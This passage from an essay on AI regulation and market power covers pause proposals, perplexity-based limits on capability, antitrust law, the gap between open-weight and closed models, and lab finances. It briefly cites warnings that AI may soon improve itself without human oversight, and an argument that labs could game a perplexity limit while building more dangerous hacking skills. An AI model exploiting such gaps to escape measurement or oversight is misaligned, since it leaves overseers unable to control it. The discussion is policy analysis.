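Axios mentions critics who fear that certification would favour companies with many lawyers, and the two episodes of that summer support their concern. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch, built a new filter in about two weeks, and sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue its case. A developer with 30 employees would have had trouble doing any of this and might have run out of money before it could offer its model again.

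### Proposals to slow down

Some proposals went beyond testing. *When AI builds itself*, a paper by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that Anthropic published in June, called for a coordinated "slowdown or pause" in developing frontier models. They argued that AI systems were approaching the point of improving themselves without meaningful human oversight. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* contrasted this call with the two companies' new models, promotions and plans to sell shares, which would put them under pressure to grow even faster. In late July, Anthropic joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in asking the government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI.

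On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. The tester records the probability the model gave to each word in a passage before seeing it. If these probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model were guessing among four equally likely words each time.

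Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Such training can greatly improve a model's hacking or research skills without improving its ability to predict text, so a lab could stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous system.

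Whether such limits would protect the leading labs depends on who has to obey them. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped at a certain level and a Chinese open-weight developer six months behind them did not, it would catch up in about six months. A company trying to protect its market would be foolish to propose this. If every developer had to stop at the limit, the followers would still catch up. A universal limit would favour closed labs only if they could meet the condition for going further and open developers couldn't. This could easily happen, because users can remove an open model's safeguards.

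These proposals are also weak evidence of sincerity, because a lab that offers to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until the others agree. Holding back a finished model would be better evidence. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported in late November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. This answer does not commit Anthropic to withholding a particular model.

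### The cartel objection

In 2023, Andreessen accused AI executives of wanting a government-protected cartel. The word fits Altman and Brockman's proposal more literally than it fits the licence he was attacking. Under the proposal, competitors would agree on how good their products are allowed to be, much as members of an ordinary cartel agree to produce less or charge more.

American antitrust law is hostile to such agreements, even when the participants say they are protecting the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors can't defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI labs that privately agreed to limit their models for safety would be making a similar argument,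 though they could point out that they were still competing on price.

The law is much more tolerant of companies that lobby together. In a 1961 case, railways had run a publicity campaign against the trucking industry, passing off some of its material as the work of independent groups. The truckers complained that the campaign had persuaded Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier loads. The Court decided that antitrust law does not forbid companies from jointly seeking a law, even to hurt a competitor. The railways in Stigler's study of truck limits had the same interest.

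Labs that sincerely feared a dangerous race would take a legal risk by agreeing among themselves to slow down, but they could safely ask the government to slow everyone down. Cynical labs seeking protection from competitors would also ask for regulation, so asking for it is weak evidence of a lab's motives.

Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but this would remove one of the main protections against the abuse that critics fear. An exemption would be less dangerous if it covered only safety limits, required the labs to publish their agreements, and barred them from discussing prices or customers. Anthropic is drafting a milder form of cooperation with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a framework for scoring jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). It would rate each technique by how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone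 could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The framework sets no limit on anyone's models, and Anthropic has invited other developers to join.

### When a costly rule can still pay

The events of 2026 are strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that the labs warn about danger because the resulting rules will burden others and spare the labs. The export order, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the subpoenas all fell on companies that had given the warnings. Neither company welcomed the summer's restrictions, and according to Bove, Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

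However, a costly rule can still benefit a company if the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose new safety rules cost every frontier developer $200 million a year (an invented figure), and a challenger with $600 million in sales gives up as a result. A large lab that keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of sales needs to win more than $400 million of the challenger's business to come out ahead. If several large labs share those customers, most or all of them will lose money on the rule. A large lab gains most when the rule removes many challengers, or one that would soon have become large.

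This version of the charge is about relative costs, so evidence that regulation hurts the labs can't rule it out. The best test is how the labs respond to proposals that would make compliance cheaper for others. Anthropic supported California's exemption for developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and all three chief executives wanted their 2026 schemes to cover only frontier models. These exemptions protect most start-ups, but a scheme that covered every frontier model, with no revenue threshold, would still apply to a start-up that built one before it had much revenue.

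The government could remove much of the large labs' advantage by paying for the tests, as it already does when CAISI examines a model. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google opposed public funding while supporting compulsory certification, the accusation would be much more convincing. But public funding would not help an open-weight developer meet a duty to monitor users or block jailbreaks after release.

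## Whether open models were shut out of the market

LeCun predicted in 2023 that a few companies would control AI if governments regulated open models out of existence. Neither the United States nor the European Union did so, and developers were still publishing strong open-weight models in December 2026. The best of them was about three months behind the closed labs on one index of ability. But closed models earn almost all of the revenue, so the market became concentrated even without that regulation.

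### Releases since 2023

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, lists 18 key open-weight releases between February 2023 and August 2026.

| Year | Releases | From Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LLaMA and Llama 2 (Meta); Mistral 7B and Mixtral (Mistral) | 0 of 4 |
| 2024 | Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 (Meta); DeepSeek V2 and V3 | 2 of 4 |
| 2025 | DeepSeek R1; Qwen3 (Alibaba); MiniMax-M1; Kimi K2 (Moonshot); GLM-4.5 (Zhipu); gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 5 of 6 |
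| 2026, to August | GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 (Zhipu); Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 4 of 4 |

The list is one researcher's selection and leaves out some large models, such as Falcon 180B and Meta's Llama 4. But it gives no sign that open releases were declining. The big change was that Chinese companies replaced Meta and Mistral as the developers.

Ramaswamy and Perault argued that the threat of restrictions had discouraged American developers. They could cite this change as support, but the timing doesn't fit their argument well. American releases declined after President Trump had revoked Biden's order, and Meta and Amazon published large open models in late 2026, after three states had enacted frontier safety laws.

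Regulation more clearly kept an open model off the market in Europe. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its next multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. But its main dispute with European regulators was about privacy and whether it could train on people's posts, and had little to do with warnings about catastrophic risk.

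### The gap in ability

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. For each major open release, he counted back from the day the weights became public to the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. He used scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta published it. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Amazon's Ergo 175. These figures show no steady trend.

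The lag also grows until the next open release. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, with a score of 337, but it was now 93 days behind because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level at the start of September. Claude Fable 5.2 had since reached 368. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

The method can understate how far open models lag, because the first closed model to pass a given score may pass it by a wide margin. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, 71 days before the release of Llama 3.1 405B. The research firm SemiAnalysis averaged each model's scores on four tests and got 86 for the Llama model and 95.5 for GPT-4o. By that measure, no open model roughly matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

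Several other estimates are longer than Raschka's. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability, up from three in its earlier estimate. Barry looked only at hacking and related skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong analyzing 17 benchmarks, separated tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

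| What was compared | Source | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model on 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Hacking and related skills | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

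Developers can train a model towards a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure may be closer to what a customer finds when using an open model for its own work. All these estimates also leave out models that closed labs have built but not released. Raschka notes that these labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

### Use and revenue

Open models are ahead on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most text there in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Google had led in the number of requests for 51 weeks until DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August.

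OpenRouter is a poor sample of AI use as a whole. Its figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or buys directly from Anthropic, and it probably attracts developers who like to compare prices. A survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData suggests a more even split. Among those who used either kind of model, 79 percent used open ones and 71 percent used closed ones, with half using both. But open models made it into finished products or services 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

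Mozilla estimated in July that open models have about a third of AI use but only 4 percent of revenue, which would mean that closed models earn about twelve times as much for the same amount of use. This comparison exaggerates the difference in what customers spend, because a company that runs an open model on its own computers pays for chips and electricity, and little or none of that spending counts as revenue from the model.

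Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023, the year of the licensing proposal, to about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI was meanwhile seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to market reports cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

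In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert counted only four substantial sellers of closed models. He found many more developers of open models, though most users relied on a few of those developers. LeCun was therefore partly right about the outcome, at least for the paid market, but customers could legally download a rival model the whole time.

### Why buyers pay more for closed models

In September, Mozilla reported that the best open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on another Artificial Analysis index, at 30 percent of the price. The percentage saved on a whole task is often much smaller, because the model's price is only a small part of what the task costs.

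Suppose a closed model costs $1 per task and fails 5 percent of the time, while an open one costs 30 cents and fails 10 percent of the time (the failure rates are invented). If each failure costs $5 to fix, the average task costs $1.25 with the closed model and 80 cents with the open one. If each failure costs $50, the closed model is cheaper, at $3.50 against $5.30. The two cost the same when a failure costs $14. Companies may therefore choose the open model for sorting customer emails and the closed one for changing their payment software.

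Lambert expected much the same division in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), where he predicted that open models would spread mainly in repetitive, automated work. He also thought closed labs could pull further ahead by training on feedback from their users. Open-weight developers get much less of this feedback because many of their users run the models elsewhere.

Models two points apart on a general index can also differ more widely on specific tests. On a test of professional work graded by experts, Mozilla reports that Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points. Under the standard Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 percent of the time. On another test, which asks a model to find several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent.

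Mozilla also asked developers in its survey what made open models difficult to use. The most common answers were the cost of computers (27 percent), security, privacy or compliance (26 percent), maintenance (24 percent) and the complexity of running the model (23 percent). Only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough.

The second answer might include some worry about AI laws, but it also covers ordinary concerns about data. Developers who had given up on open models were no more likely to mention compliance than those who still used them. They were mainly more likely to mention problems with running the models. If safety rules were driving customers away, compliance should have been a bigger reason for leaving. Mozilla promotes open-source AI and would have had good reason to report such a result.

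Switching is also expensive once a company has built its work around one product. PitchBook's investor note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) identifies Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as the company's moat. It estimates that the tool has 54 percent of the business coding market and describes it as built into customers' systems for testing and releasing software. The analysts expected leads on benchmarks to fade within a year or so, but did not expect the cost of switching to fall.

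Some customers were still looking for alternatives. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, head of the company Mill, who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and thought some open models were just as good. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Yet Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to a figure Huxiu takes from Anthropic's prospectus.

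Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave explanations other than a move to open models, including disappointing versions of Claude and an impressive new model from OpenAI, another closed lab.

Open models can limit what closed labs charge even when few customers switch, because customers can threaten to. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15* of an AI newsletter, argues that open models don't need to win market share to set the price. According to Mozilla, the cheapest model about as capable as GPT-4 cost roughly one-sixtieth as much in 2026 as it did 45 months earlier. Better chips and competition among the closed labs must account for some of the price drop.

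Publishing a model's weights also limits the company's power over prices. In August 2026, DeepSeek more than doubled what it charged for its models' output, but another company can run the same models and charge less if the licence allows it. Only Anthropic and its chosen partners can sell Claude.

### Computing power and capital

Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, or 57 percent of its revenue, Yicai reported, citing the amended prospectus. It had also committed to about $895 billion in future computing and infrastructure spending. The hypothetical $200 million annual cost of safety rules in the earlier example would be only about 1 percent of that nine-month spending.

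A newcomer has to pay for computing long before it has many customers. Anthropic spent more than ten times its revenue on computing in 2023, by Huxiu's figures. It could do so because investors were willing to cover the losses, and by October 2026 it had raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Vipra and Korinek predicted in 2023 that the market would become concentrated in this way, with or without regulation.

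Open-weight developers have a further disadvantage, because they give away what closed labs sell. Lambert argues that revenue attracts more investment, so a closed lab's lead helps pay for its next model. Meta can cover the cost of an open model from advertising, and Amazon from retail and cloud computing. Moonshot sells access to its own models but has to compete with anyone else who runs them.

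American chip controls also hold back the main Chinese open-weight developers, but they can't explain why Anthropic is ahead of Mistral or Meta, or why customers pay Anthropic more for a task that an open model already does well.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus for a stock market listing in October 2026. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises two warnings about competitors from the prospectus. Anthropic told investors that other companies might copy its models through distillation and use the copies to sell cheaper products. It also warned that strict regulation in the United States and other Western countries might let competitors in less regulated places develop and grow faster.

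Moonshot and Zhipu fit both descriptions. Anthropic therefore has a clear commercial stake in how governments treat distillation, and in whether its Chinese rivals face the same rules. This doesn't show that it warns about AI to protect that stake. The second warning counts somewhat against the charge, because Anthropic told investors that regulation could help its rivals. But companies list every plausible risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so we can't tell from either warning how likely Anthropic thought the problem was.

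Mowshowitz, who worries about extinction himself, found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly in its prospectus and played the danger down "quite a lot". He thought Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The prospectus was an obvious place for warnings if Anthropic used them to impress investors, as Ng had suggested AI companies might. Huxiu did count six warnings in it about dangers from AI itself, including weapons development and systems that improve themselves.

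Market share is only one kind of control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters after the listing. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, will generally choose a majority of the board. Competition from open models can reduce the power this gives a small group of people, since customers can leave, but it has less effect on what the group does with models it never releases.

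### Meta's change of policy

Meta was the largest company backing open models in 2023. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended releasing them in July 2024 by pointing out that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to AI models. Giving them away therefore cost Meta less than it would have cost OpenAI, and a widely used open model would keep Meta from depending on a competitor's.

A year later, in July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote more cautiously that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta also had commercial reasons to keep a better model to itself, because Llama 4 had disappointed many developers that spring and the company was spending heavily to catch up. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's safety argument because he sells a closed model has the same reason to be suspicious of Zuckerberg's.

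In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, a closed model that Patience describes as Meta's first at the frontier alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and can run on two powerful desktop computers. Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model so far, and Ergo surpassed it about six weeks later.

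Patience doubts that the arrangement will make money. Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell Muse Wonder, and many potential buyers will find the free model good enough. Meta's free model therefore competes with its paid one, just as free models from other companies compete with those of closed labs.

Meta chose not to publish the weights of Muse Wonder, its best model, though no law prevented it from doing so. Three months earlier, it had signed Nvidia's letter in defence of open weights. Start-ups that had built products on Llama could keep the versions they had, but they had no right to Meta's next model.
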